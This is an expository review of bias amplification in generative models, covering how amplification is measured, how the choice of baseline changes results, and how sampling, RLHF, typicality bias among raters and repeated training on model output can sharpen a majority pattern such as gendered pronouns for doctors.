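# Bias amplification in generative models trained on typical data

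## The argument and how amplification is measured

Bias amplification occurs when a model's output is skewed in the same direction as a stated baseline, but more strongly. The baseline can be the data the model learned from, human answers to the same prompt, or official statistics. Researchers described the effect in 2017 in systems that label photographs, and have since looked for it in generative models, which write text or make images.

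One argument that generative models are especially prone to amplifying bias starts from the observation that most writing describes ordinary cases. A model learns those cases too well, raters prefer its more familiar answers, and those answers end up in the next model's training data. If every step holds, a modest majority in human writing could become a near-certainty in machine writing. If some steps fail, models might only reproduce human bias, or even show a bias in the opposite direction.

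### How developers train a language model

Training begins with text prediction. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined gender bias in OLMo 7B, an open model trained this way on 2.46 trillion tokens. A model at this stage is called a base model, and it only continues text.

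Over many passages, a base model scores best when its probabilities match the real frequencies. If "he" comes next in 70 of 100 otherwise identical passages, the best prediction is 70%, and a model that predicted 100% would score very badly on the other 30. So training on text prediction alone favors copying the frequencies in the data. Any amplification has to come from imperfect learning, later training, or the way a program picks words from the probabilities.

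Choosing words from a model's probabilities is called sampling. In an invented example, a base model continues a sentence about a doctor with "he" 70 times in 100 and "she" 30 times. If the program draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, the split stays at 70:30 over many runs. If it always picks the most likely word, the doctor is "he" every time, though the model itself has not changed. A setting called temperature allows results between these two, with lower values favouring the more likely word by an amount that a simple formula gives. The example leaves out "they", which models underuse for male- and female-dominated jobs alike, according to *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), which covers 22 models.

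Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of learning: demonstrations, comparisons and rewards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it is trained on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable than the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does this by comparing several answers to the same prompt. The scorer can be an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons to predict what people would prefer. When a reward model is used, the method is called reinforcement learning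 from human feedback (RLHF).

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that each of these stages could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias, through different mechanisms. Testing only the finished model doesn't show how each stage affected the bias. OLMo 3, a later model in the same family, can be tested stage by stage because its developers released a copy after every stage. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used those copies in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*.

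### Typical data, and two kinds of bias

In this argument, "normalised data" means typical data, meaning text or images in which socially common cases dominate and exceptions are rare or have been filtered out. Statisticians usually use the term differently, for numbers that have been rescaled. "Counter-normalised examples", or counter-examples, go against the common pattern, such as a biography of a male nurse. A counter-example need not be difficult for the model, unlike an adversarial example, which a tester picks because the model will probably fall back on a stereotype or fail.

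"Bias" also has two meanings. Social bias concerns groups of people, such as which groups a model portrays as doctors or whose opinions it repeats. Statistical bias is the over-production of any common answer, on any subject. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a very pure case, in which most models favoured option C even though all four options were empty. A more familiar case is the overuse of certain character names in fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) uses a definition of "slop" as phrasing that is orders of magnitude more frequent in model output than in human text, with character names as one of its four types.

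A model that always calls doctors "he" shows both social and statistical bias. Still, evidence of one kind of bias is weak evidence of the other. For example, a model can give the heroine of every story the same name, which is a strong statistical bias, while over-representing women. Developers also have a reason to train against stereotypes about women, but little reason to train against a preference for option C in multiple-choice questions.

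### The four claims

The argument comes apart into four claims:

1. Typical cases dominate the training data.
2. Training enlarges their share.
3. Feedback rewards conformity.
4. Model output returns as training data and compounds the effect.

A model can amplify a bias at a single stage without any loop, so the claims about training and feedback can each be true on their own. The prediction that one-sidedness will keep growing also depends on the loop.

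Typical cases are common almost by definition, but the claim that training text is more skewed than the world it describes can be tested by counting. Thaler and colleagues did this for Dolma, the text used to pretrain OLMo 7B. They sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and looked for gendered words in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations leaned female, and women made up a smaller share in the text than in US labour statistics. This is decent support for the claim, though it comes from one mostly English corpus. The demonstrations later used to tune the model were more balanced, at 61% male to 39% female.

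A base model that writes "he" at or below the rate in its data would be evidence against the claim that training enlarges the majority. The base OLMo 7B instead under-represented women somewhat more than its training data, Dolma, does. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning made output more uniform than the target data in some cases and more varied in others, depending on the model and the dataset. That seems enough to reject the claim as a general law about training. These results are still consistent with the weaker claim that training often enlarges the majority, which leaves the question of when it does.

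The claim about feedback combines a preference with an effect. The preference is typicality bias: raters tend to prefer familiar text. In 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, on which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* draws, annotators favoured answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even among answers matched on correctness. If that is right, a reward model that captured human preferences perfectly would still have this bias, and an imperfect one might exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines features such as length and list formatting in the human comparisons behind four reward models, and suggests that the models may turn imbalances in these features into rules of thumb.

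The part of the argument about taste would be refuted if raters did not prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. The part about effect would be refuted if tuned models were less skewed than their base models. The effect on style looks fairly secure, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models write less varied text than their base models do. The same paper found that post-training hardly shifts a model's preference towards predictable writing when the model acts as judge, which matters if models replace human raters. There is already contrary evidence on social bias. Gadhia and colleagues found that the odds of an OLMo 3 story being about a woman rose with every stage of post-training. Raters' preference for familiar answers can conflict with their sense of what is acceptable.

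Bias compounds only if model output reaches later training sets and the models trained on it become more skewed. Either condition can fail. Researchers can test the second by training a model on its own output for several rounds and measuring the skew. If the skew stays flat, or a realistic supply of human text keeps it from growing, bias does not compound. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran this type of experiment on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They use "bias amplification" only for bias that grows progressively over such rounds, which is narrower than the definition above, and they distinguish it from model collapse, in which repeated training on model output degrades the text itself. Biderman and colleagues leave open whether synthetic data (training text written by a model) compounds bias or merely makes it harder to detect. If it mostly hides bias,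 the simple form of the argument is also in doubt, because the skew that an auditor can measure would stop growing.

### Measuring amplification

The measure is a subtraction:

amplification = output skew − baseline skew

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on automated scoring of English learners' work, defines bias amplification as the gap between two groups in the model's predictions minus the same gap in the data. The result is positive when the model widens the gap in the same direction as in the data. When there are only two possible answers, it is enough to track the share of the model's answers that match the baseline's majority answer. The model amplifies the bias if that share rises from the baseline, reproduces it if the share stays about the same, and dampens it if the share falls but remains above half. If the share falls below half, the bias has reversed.

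A model that copies a 90:10 split exactly scores zero on this scale, and *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) warns against reading such a score as a sign of unbiased predictions. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) presents this as part of the measure's purpose, since the measure requires no prior view about whether groups ought to come out equal. Liu and colleagues, who train models on opinion data with known mixtures, note that a corpus with a 90% majority leaves room for at most 10 points of amplification, while a 60% majority leaves room for 40. A small score on very lopsided data may therefore mean very little.

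The measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). Their model labeled photographs with the activity, the people and objects involved, and the role of each. After they removed activities that do not involve people, 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 images remained. For each verb, they computed the share of women among the people performing it, first from the training labels and then from the model's labels for new photographs, assuming the new photographs resembled the training ones. For cooking, women's share was 66% in the training labels and 84% in the model's predictions.

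The abstract reports that cooking is "over 33% more likely" to involve women than men in the training set, and that the model raises the disparity to 68%. These figures are easy to misread. Both are gaps between the women's and men's shares, in percentage points (about 67 minus 33, then 84 minus 16). Women were in fact about twice as likely as men to be the cook in the training photographs. Some later audits instead measure how far the women's share is from an even split, before and after, and divide one distance by the other. By that measure the skew more than doubled, from 16 points to 34. The same change can therefore be reported as an 18-point rise in the women's share, a 35-point rise in the gap, or an increase in skew of over 100%.

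Amplification was also unusually large for cooking. The average was 5.0 points for verbs and 3.6 points for 66 kinds of object in MS-COCO, a second photograph collection. Amplification occurred in 45.75% of the verbs and 65.67% of the objects. It was strongest for verbs with lopsided training data, averaging 7.2 points where one gender made up more than 70% of the examples. "Tuning", which was 88% male in the training data, became entirely male in the model's predictions.

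A likely reason is that the model often could not recognize what the picture showed. It got the verb and a role right only about 24% of the time, and an unsure model gains accuracy by guessing whatever usually goes together. The analogy with text generation is weaker here. A labeller that got every photograph right would amplify nothing, but a prompt about an unnamed doctor has no right answer, so only the share over many outputs can be compared with anything.

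*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found faults in the measure that affect any use of it. MS-COCO contains about two and a half times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the oven photographs, so the 2017 measure treats ovens as male-leaning, although men's share of the whole collection is much higher. When the model then linked ovens even more closely with women, the measure recorded a drop in bias. The model also labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Resetting the one threshold responsible cut the measured amplification for objects from .040 to .001, while the correction that Zhao and colleagues had designed for the purpose cut it only to .021. This suggests that most of what looked like many separate stereotypes about objects was a general tendency to label too many people as men.

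Their remaining objection is that the 2017 measure doesn't distinguish the direction of an error. It combines cases where a model wrongly predicts a keyboard because a man is present with cases where it wrongly predicts a man because a keyboard is present. Prompts about occupations mostly avoid this problem because they specify the job and leave only the gender open.

### One output, several baselines

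Even with a sound measure, whether the same output counts as amplification can depend on the baseline. In the OLMo 3 experiment, Gadhia and colleagues asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations, such as doctor, without stating a gender. After supervised fine-tuning, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model. The fine-tuning data contain 7.7% more female than male words overall, so the shift looks like amplification when the baseline is the overall word count. But mentions of those 15 occupations in the same data lean male, and against that baseline the shift runs the opposite way. The researchers conclude that neither statistic explains the shift.

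With US labour statistics for 2025 as the baseline, the result is again mixed, this time varying by job. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, women made up a larger share of the model's characters than of the workforce. That counts as amplification for nurses, most of whom are women, but as dampening for a job in which most workers are men, or as reversal if most of the characters in that job are women.

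A balanced baseline poses a different problem because it has no bias to amplify. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and a classifier then labelled 53.7% of the model's articles right-leaning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 had already produced 46.8% right-leaning articles and hardly any left-leaning ones. The result therefore counts as amplification if the baseline is the original model, but not if it is the training articles.

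An image generator's amplification score also depends on the baseline. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, scored the same pictures from Google's Imagen 4 Fast at +0.60% against US labour data and −2.00% against global data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) lists social workers under an "amplification gap", but women are 82% of US social workers and 22% of those in one model's images, which reverses the female majority rather than amplifying it. Thaler and colleagues count any rise in women's share as positive amplification, so a model that shows a male-dominated job as evenly split would score as amplifying bias.

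In the doctor example, a model that writes "he" in 70 of 100 continuations amplifies the skew if the figure in the training text was 60, reproduces it if the figure was 70, and dampens it if the figure was 80. If post-training raises the model's figure to 90, the tuned model amplifies its base model's skew by 20 points, whatever the training text contained. If post-training lowers it to 30, the skew has reversed. The training data or the base model serves as the baseline for measuring what training did, but one needs official statistics to judge whether readers get a false picture of the medical profession. Wang and Russakovsky add that aiming for zero amplification treats the correlations in the data as the desired truth, which is unsuitable when the aim is to allocate resources fairly.

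A developer who has chosen a target still has to work out how to reach it. Biderman and colleagues pose this as an open problem, using the example of someone who wants an image generator to show women in each profession at their rate in US labour statistics and has to decide how many women to put in the training data. Matching the target rate in the training data is not enough, and no known training method reliably produces the desired result.

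## Mathematical results on how a majority pattern grows

### Amplification without feedback

The simplest reason a model can fail to match the rate in its training data, even without human feedback, is that many programs must give a single answer. Suppose a classifier must label the doctor in each photograph as a man or a woman, 70% of the doctors are men, and the photographs are too blurred to give any clue. Answering "man" every time is right in 70% of cases. Answering "man" for a random 70% of the photographs and "woman" for the rest is right in only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training for accuracy alone therefore turns a 70% majority in the data into 100% of the answers.

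Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out what happens between a useless picture and a clear one. They assume that the clues follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, and that the clues are independent of one another within each group. D is the distance between the two groups' average clues, in standard deviations. If the majority's true share is p, even the best possible classifier over-predicts it by

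1 − p − (1 − p)·Φ(b + D/2) − p·Φ(b − D/2), where b = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D

and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With p = 0.7, the classifier answers "man" 73% of the time when D = 2, 83% when D = 1, and 96% when D = 0.5. With p = 0.5 the excess is zero at any distance. Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, in the sense that any correction makes the classifier less accurate. On four real datasets the excess roughly followed the formula. In one of them, on drug use, the majority share was 78% and the classifier over-predicted it by 12 points.

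A language model that only assigns probabilities still does best by matching the 70%, so for text, this result seems to apply more to how a program picks words than to what the model has learned.

Leino and colleagues also found amplification that comes from learning and occurs even when the data is split 50:50. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, gives too much weight to weak clues until it has processed enough examples. If most of the weak clues point towards one group, the errors add up in that group's favour. In simulations with 100, 500 and 1,000 training examples, the skew shrank as the number of examples grew. Deleting the overweighted clues from an image model that labelled celebrities "attractive" removed 95% of its prediction bias. If the effect carries over to language models, it would probably appear mainly with rare occupations,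 because the training data contains much less text about them than about doctors.

Amplification also depends on model size and length of training. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* tested this with small pictures, inverting some of them to represent membership of a social group. The researchers controlled how strongly inversion correlated with the correct label, and the models consistently exaggerated any partial correlation. On the harder pictures, low-capacity and high-capacity models both amplified more than those in the middle. The researchers suspect that small models rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones use it as an extra cue to become more confident. The penalty on large weights that gave the best accuracy (0.00019) was weaker than the one that gave the least amplification (0.00052), so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may accept some avoidable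 bias.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, derived similar behaviour for ridge regression, a form of linear prediction with a penalty on large weights. They define bias as the difference in error between two groups, and amplification as a larger difference under one shared model than under two separate models, one per group. Amplification can occur even when the groups are equally large. In one set of calculations, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the difference, and smaller models reduced it.

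Their own test with handwritten digits showed bias being dampened instead. They coloured the digits red or green at random, then gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones a wrong label. Models trained separately on each colour had very unequal error rates, but a single model trained on both learned from the cleaner red digits and did about equally well on both colours. The theory had predicted this. However, the theory covers linear models and data that follow bell curves, and a gap in error rates can't be converted into a share of "he", so it is only indirect evidence about generated text.

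### What feedback does to a 70:30 split

RLHF gives the model a different objective. The developer wants high scores from the reward model but doesn't want the tuned model to drift too far from the model it started from. The usual objective is

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, base model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(tuned probability ÷ base probability) over the tuned model's answers. The number β sets the price of drifting away, so a small β gives the reward more influence. (The starting point is often a model that has already been through SFT. "Base model" here means whichever model the KL term refers to.)

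With only two answers, the best solution takes a few lines. Let p be the tuned model's probability of "he", let the base model's be 0.7, and let r(he) and r(she) be the rewards. The quantity to maximise is

p·r(he) + (1 − p)·r(she) − β·[p·ln(p/0.7) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/0.3)]

Setting its slope to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(0.7/0.3) + (r(he) − r(she))/β

or, in terms of odds,

tuned odds = base odds × exp(reward gap/β)

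With any number of answers, each answer's probability after tuning is proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this standard result. If the two answers earn the same reward, their odds are multiplied by 1 and the split stays at 70:30. Feedback amplifies the majority only if the majority answer earns a higher reward.

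Such a difference can come from the raters' preferences. Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B is exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]. If raters choose "he" in 70 of 100 comparisons, a perfect reward model scores "he" higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With β = 1 the multiplier is 7/3, which raises the base model's odds of 7/3 to 49/9. The tuned model writes "he" 84.5% of the time and "she" 15.5%, although the base model and the raters each favored "he" by only 70:30.

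Lowering the sampling temperature can produce the same 84.5:15.5 split without any feedback. At temperature T, a program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 it squares them, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 84.5% and 15.5%. A user can undo the temperature setting, whereas RLHF changes the model itself.

Whether RLHF amplifies therefore depends on three numbers:

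| Base model: "he" | Raters who choose "he" | β | Tuned model: "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 1 | 70% |
| 50% | 70% | 1 | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 1 | 84.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 0.5 | 92.7% |
| 70% | 30% | 1 | 50% |
| 99% | 30% | 1 | 97.7% |

A balanced base model with β = 1 ends at exactly 70:30, matching the raters' preference. Amplification at β = 1 comes from counting the majority twice, once in the base model and once in the reward. This is a concern if both splits have the same origin. For example, if raters favour "he" only because they have read the same kind of text the model was trained on, their preference adds no independent evidence for "he".

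In the last row, raters prefer "she" by 70 to 30, yet the tuned model writes "he" almost every time because the base model almost never wrote anything else. The University of Pennsylvania describes work on this problem by Jiancong Xiao, Weijie Su and Qi Long, who call it preference collapse. They find that training on human feedback often favours majority opinions and sidelines minority ones. A small β can also cause preference collapse. With β = 0.1, if raters prefer "he" by 70 to 30, even a model that started out balanced will write "he" more than 99.9% of the time.

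The simplest form of their remedy, preference matching RLHF, maximises the average of reward − ln(tuned probability). This objective drops the penalty for departing from the base model and rewards the tuned model for spreading its probability across answers. For two answers, the same calculation as before gives tuned odds of exp(reward gap), which is 7/3 for a 70:30 preference, regardless of the base model's odds. The tuned model then matches its raters' preferences, including any prejudice they share.

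Matching is harder for free text because almost every possible string of words is gibberish, and a reward model trained on sensible answers scores gibberish unreliably. Xiao, Su and Long therefore use a conditional version, which applies the matching only to answers that already have an appreciable probability under the base model. This seems sensible, but it leaves out the answers that the base model has almost stopped producing, where preference collapse is worst.

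The formula describes the best possible solution, and real training may stop well short of it. A real reward also depends on everything else in the answer, and the model uses the same parameters for millions of prompts, so it can't adjust the odds for doctors in isolation. DPO aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Experiments are needed to determine how closely SFT, DPO and GRPO follow these mathematical results.

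### A preference for familiar text

The 84.5% result needed raters who favour "he". Zhang and colleagues show that a general taste for familiar text would be enough. They split the reward into two main parts:

reward = true merit + α × ln(base probability)

plus a noise term that cancels out. The number α measures typicality bias. If it is above zero, the more probable of two equally good answers earns more. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

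tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true merit/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When the answers have equal merit, only the power γ changes their proportions. With α = β, γ is 2, and squaring 0.7 and 0.3 gives 84.5:15.5 again. The raters in this version may have no view about men and women, but if they like text that reads as expected, the base model's majority still grows. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that mechanisms of this kind persist as preference data grow.

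To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, then checked whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Raising an answer's typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above increased its chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical correction for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

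They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. Across five base models, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These results are weaker evidence of a human taste than the HelpSteer result, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the four datasets and another mixes sources. But even the equally correct answers compared in HelpSteer can differ in merit. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable than a muddled one, in which case part of α reflects good judgement.

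The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in the doctor example, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Using it directly would give γ = 1.57 and a "he" share of 79% with β = 1, and a share of 99.7% with β = 0.1. If two 100-token answers differ only in one pronoun, and the other tokens are equally probable in both, their average log-probabilities differ by a hundredth of ln(7/3). An α of 0.57 then raises "he" from 70% to only 70.1% with β = 1, and to 71% with β = 0.1. The estimate therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size for any particular stereotype.

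Reward models can add their own bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may favour the writing style of the base model it was built from, and so inflate the scores of models with the same origin regardless of answer quality. In the formula, this would act like a larger α, even if no rater preferred familiar text.

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, to get around typicality bias. They ask the model for several answers and a probability for each, for example five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. They argue that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, but that when the request is for a distribution, this response can itself be varied. In the doctor example, a request for one continuation would return "he" every time. A request for a list of different continuations would return "he" and "she" once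 each, which gives a 50:50 split if the user picks at random. A request for continuations with probabilities could return 70% for "he" and 30% for "she".

The proof shows only that the last of these is possible, and it assumes a completely collapsed model. The test results are fairly encouraging. In creative writing, the method made output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked to name US states, models under direct prompting repeatedly gave answers such as California and Texas, while the method's stated probabilities came close to the states' frequencies in a large body of training text. More capable models gained more, but generating several answers takes more computation than generating one. The method is limited as a remedy for social bias because it aims to recover the base model's distribution, so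 if that distribution leans 70:30, the output will still lean 70:30 when the method succeeds.

### What counter-examples change

The same formula shows how much work a counter-example would have to do. Suppose that typicality bias has a strength α, and that the developer wants the tuned model to keep the base model's 70:30 split. "She" must then earn more true merit than "he" by exactly

α × ln(7/3)

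which is 0.85 when α = 1. Familiarity gives "he" a lead of that size, and the extra merit cancels it. β drops out of the condition, because once the total rewards are equal it doesn't matter how heavily they count. In practical terms, raters have to choose "she" as often as "he" overall, familiarity included. If they chose on merit alone they would pick "she" 70% of the time.

A rarer answer requires more merit to keep its share. For a 99:1 split, the required merit is α × ln(99), or about 4.6 when α = 1, so the rare answer needs much stronger support in the comparisons. Moving the doctor from 70:30 to 50:50 requires an advantage of (α + β) × ln(7/3), because the reward must also offset the base model's own skew.

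Counter-examples can instead be added to the base model's training text, where they change the odds before γ sharpens them. With γ = 2, a base model at 60.4% "he" ends at 70%, while one at 50% stays at 50% because neither answer is more familiar than the other. A developer might therefore have to make the training data more balanced than the output they want. This conclusion assumes that the base model reproduces the frequencies in its data and that it generalizes from each biography of a female doctor to doctors in general. Both assumptions need to be tested by experiment.

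### Repeated training with and without a push

Suppose each new model trains only on text from the previous one. Even a model that copies frequencies perfectly will then lose variety, because each generation trains on a finite sample. If the first model writes "he" with probability 70%, a sample of 100 sentences might contain "he" in 73 or 66 of them, and the next model learns that frequency instead. These changes average out to zero, so the average over many separate chains stays at 70%. But each single chain drifts until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. Because the average is still 70%, 70% of the chains must end with "he" every time and 30% with "she" every time.

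Chance alone changes common patterns slowly. The probability that two outputs from the same model differ falls on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n in each generation, where n is the sample size. With samples of 100 sentences, it halves after about 69 generations. With a million sentences, that takes about 690,000 generations. Rare content is much more likely to be lost. A fact that appears once in 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from the next sample of 10,000, and it doesn't come back without human text. Chance alone is therefore a good explanation for the early loss of exceptions, but a poor one for a fast-growing majority.

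A small push in one direction changes the share much faster. Suppose each generation raises the probabilities to the power 1.2, a mild form of the sharpening above. The "he" share goes from 70% to 73%, then 77%, then 81%, and reaches 99.5% after ten generations. The exponents multiply, so three rounds at 1.2 equal one round at 1.73. This version of the argument about typical data, in which the bias keeps growing, depends on two strong assumptions, that every generation sharpens by the same amount and that no human text enters after the start.

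Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, dropped the second assumption. In their set-up, m new human examples and k new model examples join the training data in each round. They call a training method "uniformly faithful" with error δ if the bias of its output stays, on average, within δ of the bias in whatever data it trains on. The total amplification can then never exceed

δ × (m + k)/m

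however many rounds follow. A simplified version shows where this comes from. Let f be the model-written fraction of the data, k/(m + k). The first model is off by at most δ. The next training set inherits at most fδ of that error, and the next model adds another δ. Continuing in this way gives δ(1 + f + f² + …), which adds up to δ/(1 − f), the same as the bound.

Suppose δ is 2 percentage points and people write "he" 70% of the time. If half of each new batch comes from the model, the share can't go above 74%. If the model writes 80% of the batch, the limit rises to 80%. At 95%, the bound allows a rise of 40 points, which would take the share past 100%, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The exponent of 1.2 moves any share by at most about 4 points per round, so with half human data the limit is roughly 78%. Working through the rounds takes the model's output to just under that,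 whereas with pure model text the same exponent would eventually take it close to 100%.

The most important factor is therefore whether δ is small. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with pictures of female health workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, in which nobody could tell the nurses from the doctors. The most accurate classifier labels every new picture "nurse". If its labels make up half of the next dataset, the share labeled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that draws its labels at random in the original proportions keeps the share at 67% but makes more mistakes.

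Their experiments mostly fit the theory. They trained an image classifier on data in which half the pictures showed dogs. After about 90 rounds, its share of "dog" answers had risen by 0.8 points with 80% model-labelled data and by 0.3 points with 50%. In photographs of activities with a female majority, the first model answered "female" 90% of the time, compared with 70% in the data, so δ was about 20 points and the bound set no useful limit on the growth. Within 16 rounds, the share had reached 97% with 80% model-labelled data and 95% with 50%. Activities with a male majority became more male over the same period.

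For text, amplification depended heavily on how the model chose words. Taori and Hashimoto fine-tuned GPT-2 repeatedly on data that were 80% model-written and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. With random sampling from the likelier words, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 per output. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded the bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover beam search because beam search has no guarantee of a small δ, but it shows that developers can rely on the bound only if they can check its condition. In the same experiment, toxic output under beam search fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, compared with 23% in the human data. Taori and Hashimoto count this as amplification because the distance from the data grew, but by the definition used here it is dampening.

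The theory assumes that the distribution of human data, the fraction of model-written data and the kinds of input people supply all stay fixed. Taori and Hashimoto estimate δ from the first model alone, which may understate it. They also note that people post the outputs they like, whereas the theory treats every output as equally likely to return to the training data.

### Where a chain of learners ends up

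The bound limits how far a chain can move but gives no destination. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues take up this question with iterated learning, a theory first developed for human language. Each learner infers a rule from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. A Bayesian learner weighs two things:

probability of a rule given the examples ∝ probability of the examples under that rule × prior probability of the rule

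A learner's prior is the probability it gives each possible rule before seeing any examples. When each learner trains on the previous one's output, information about the original human data fades, but every learner applies the same prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cites the classic result that such a chain converges to the prior. Suppose there are two rules, "doctors are mostly men" and "doctors are mostly women", with a prior of 60:40, and each learner picks a rule at random in proportion to its probability given the examples. In the long run, learners pick the "men" rule 60% of the time, whether the original human text favored men 70:30 or 95:5, so the majority shrinks in both cases.

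The result is different if each learner adopts the single most probable rule. If the examples are always too few to favour the "women" rule by more than 1.5 to 1, they can never overturn the 60:40 prior, and every learner adopts the "men" rule. A slight lean in the prior becomes a certainty, for much the same reason as with the blurred photographs. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) summarises Ren and colleagues' finding in similar terms: iterated learning gradually amplifies subtle biases in a language model's prior.

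These chains amplify the learner's own bias, which need not favour the majority pattern in the training text. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats next-token training as a source of bias towards frequent items. If that is right, the learner's bias would usually favour the majority, though the theory alone doesn't guarantee it. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) reports that even in models of human language change, the learner's bias can work for or against settling on a single variant, depending on prior expectations and on how many examples the learner hears.

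Ren and colleagues report that experiments with several language models supported their predictions. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* notes that those experiments put the examples in the prompt without retraining the model, so it tests the theory with fine-tuning. It passes 50,000 passages from each generation to the next and predicts that a sample of this size will slow amplification without stopping it. The theory still treats models as ideal Bayesian learners, though neural networks are far from ideal, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* acknowledges. Most iterated-learning studies also assume that all learners share the same biases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes what happens when learners' biases differ as an open question, and this case is more realistic for a web that holds text from people and from many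 different models.

### Loops in which people choose the outputs

People rarely publish everything a model gives them. Image generators such as Midjourney offer four pictures for each prompt, the user picks a favourite, and some training datasets contain only the favourites. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when the next model trains on such choices. They assume that a user sees K outputs and picks one, with each output's chance of being picked proportional to exp(reward), an extension of the Bradley–Terry rule. The next model then learns the distribution of the picks.

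When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(reward) and rescales. After t rounds, the result is the same as RLHF with β = 1/t, so the penalty for moving away from the original model weakens with each round. Ordinary training on the outputs users pick has this effect without anyone training a reward model or tuning for a reward.

Suppose 70% of pictures of doctors show men, and users prefer a picture of a man by 70 to 30. After one round, the share of men is 78.4% with two pictures per prompt, 81.9% with four, and 84.5% with very many, which is the RLHF result for β = 1. With very many pictures, the share rises to 92.7% after a second round and 96.7% after a third. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward keeps rising, and that it rises faster the more the outputs differ in reward. The loop ends when only outputs with the highest reward are left and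 reward no longer varies.

The loop amplifies the output users prefer, which may not be the most common one. If the same loop starts with 70% pictures of men but users favour pictures of women by 55 to 45, women become the majority in the fifth round and their share keeps rising towards 100%. If users have no preference, selection has no effect and the shares change only by chance. This result therefore supports the argument about typical data only if people have some reason to pick the majority case, such as typicality bias.

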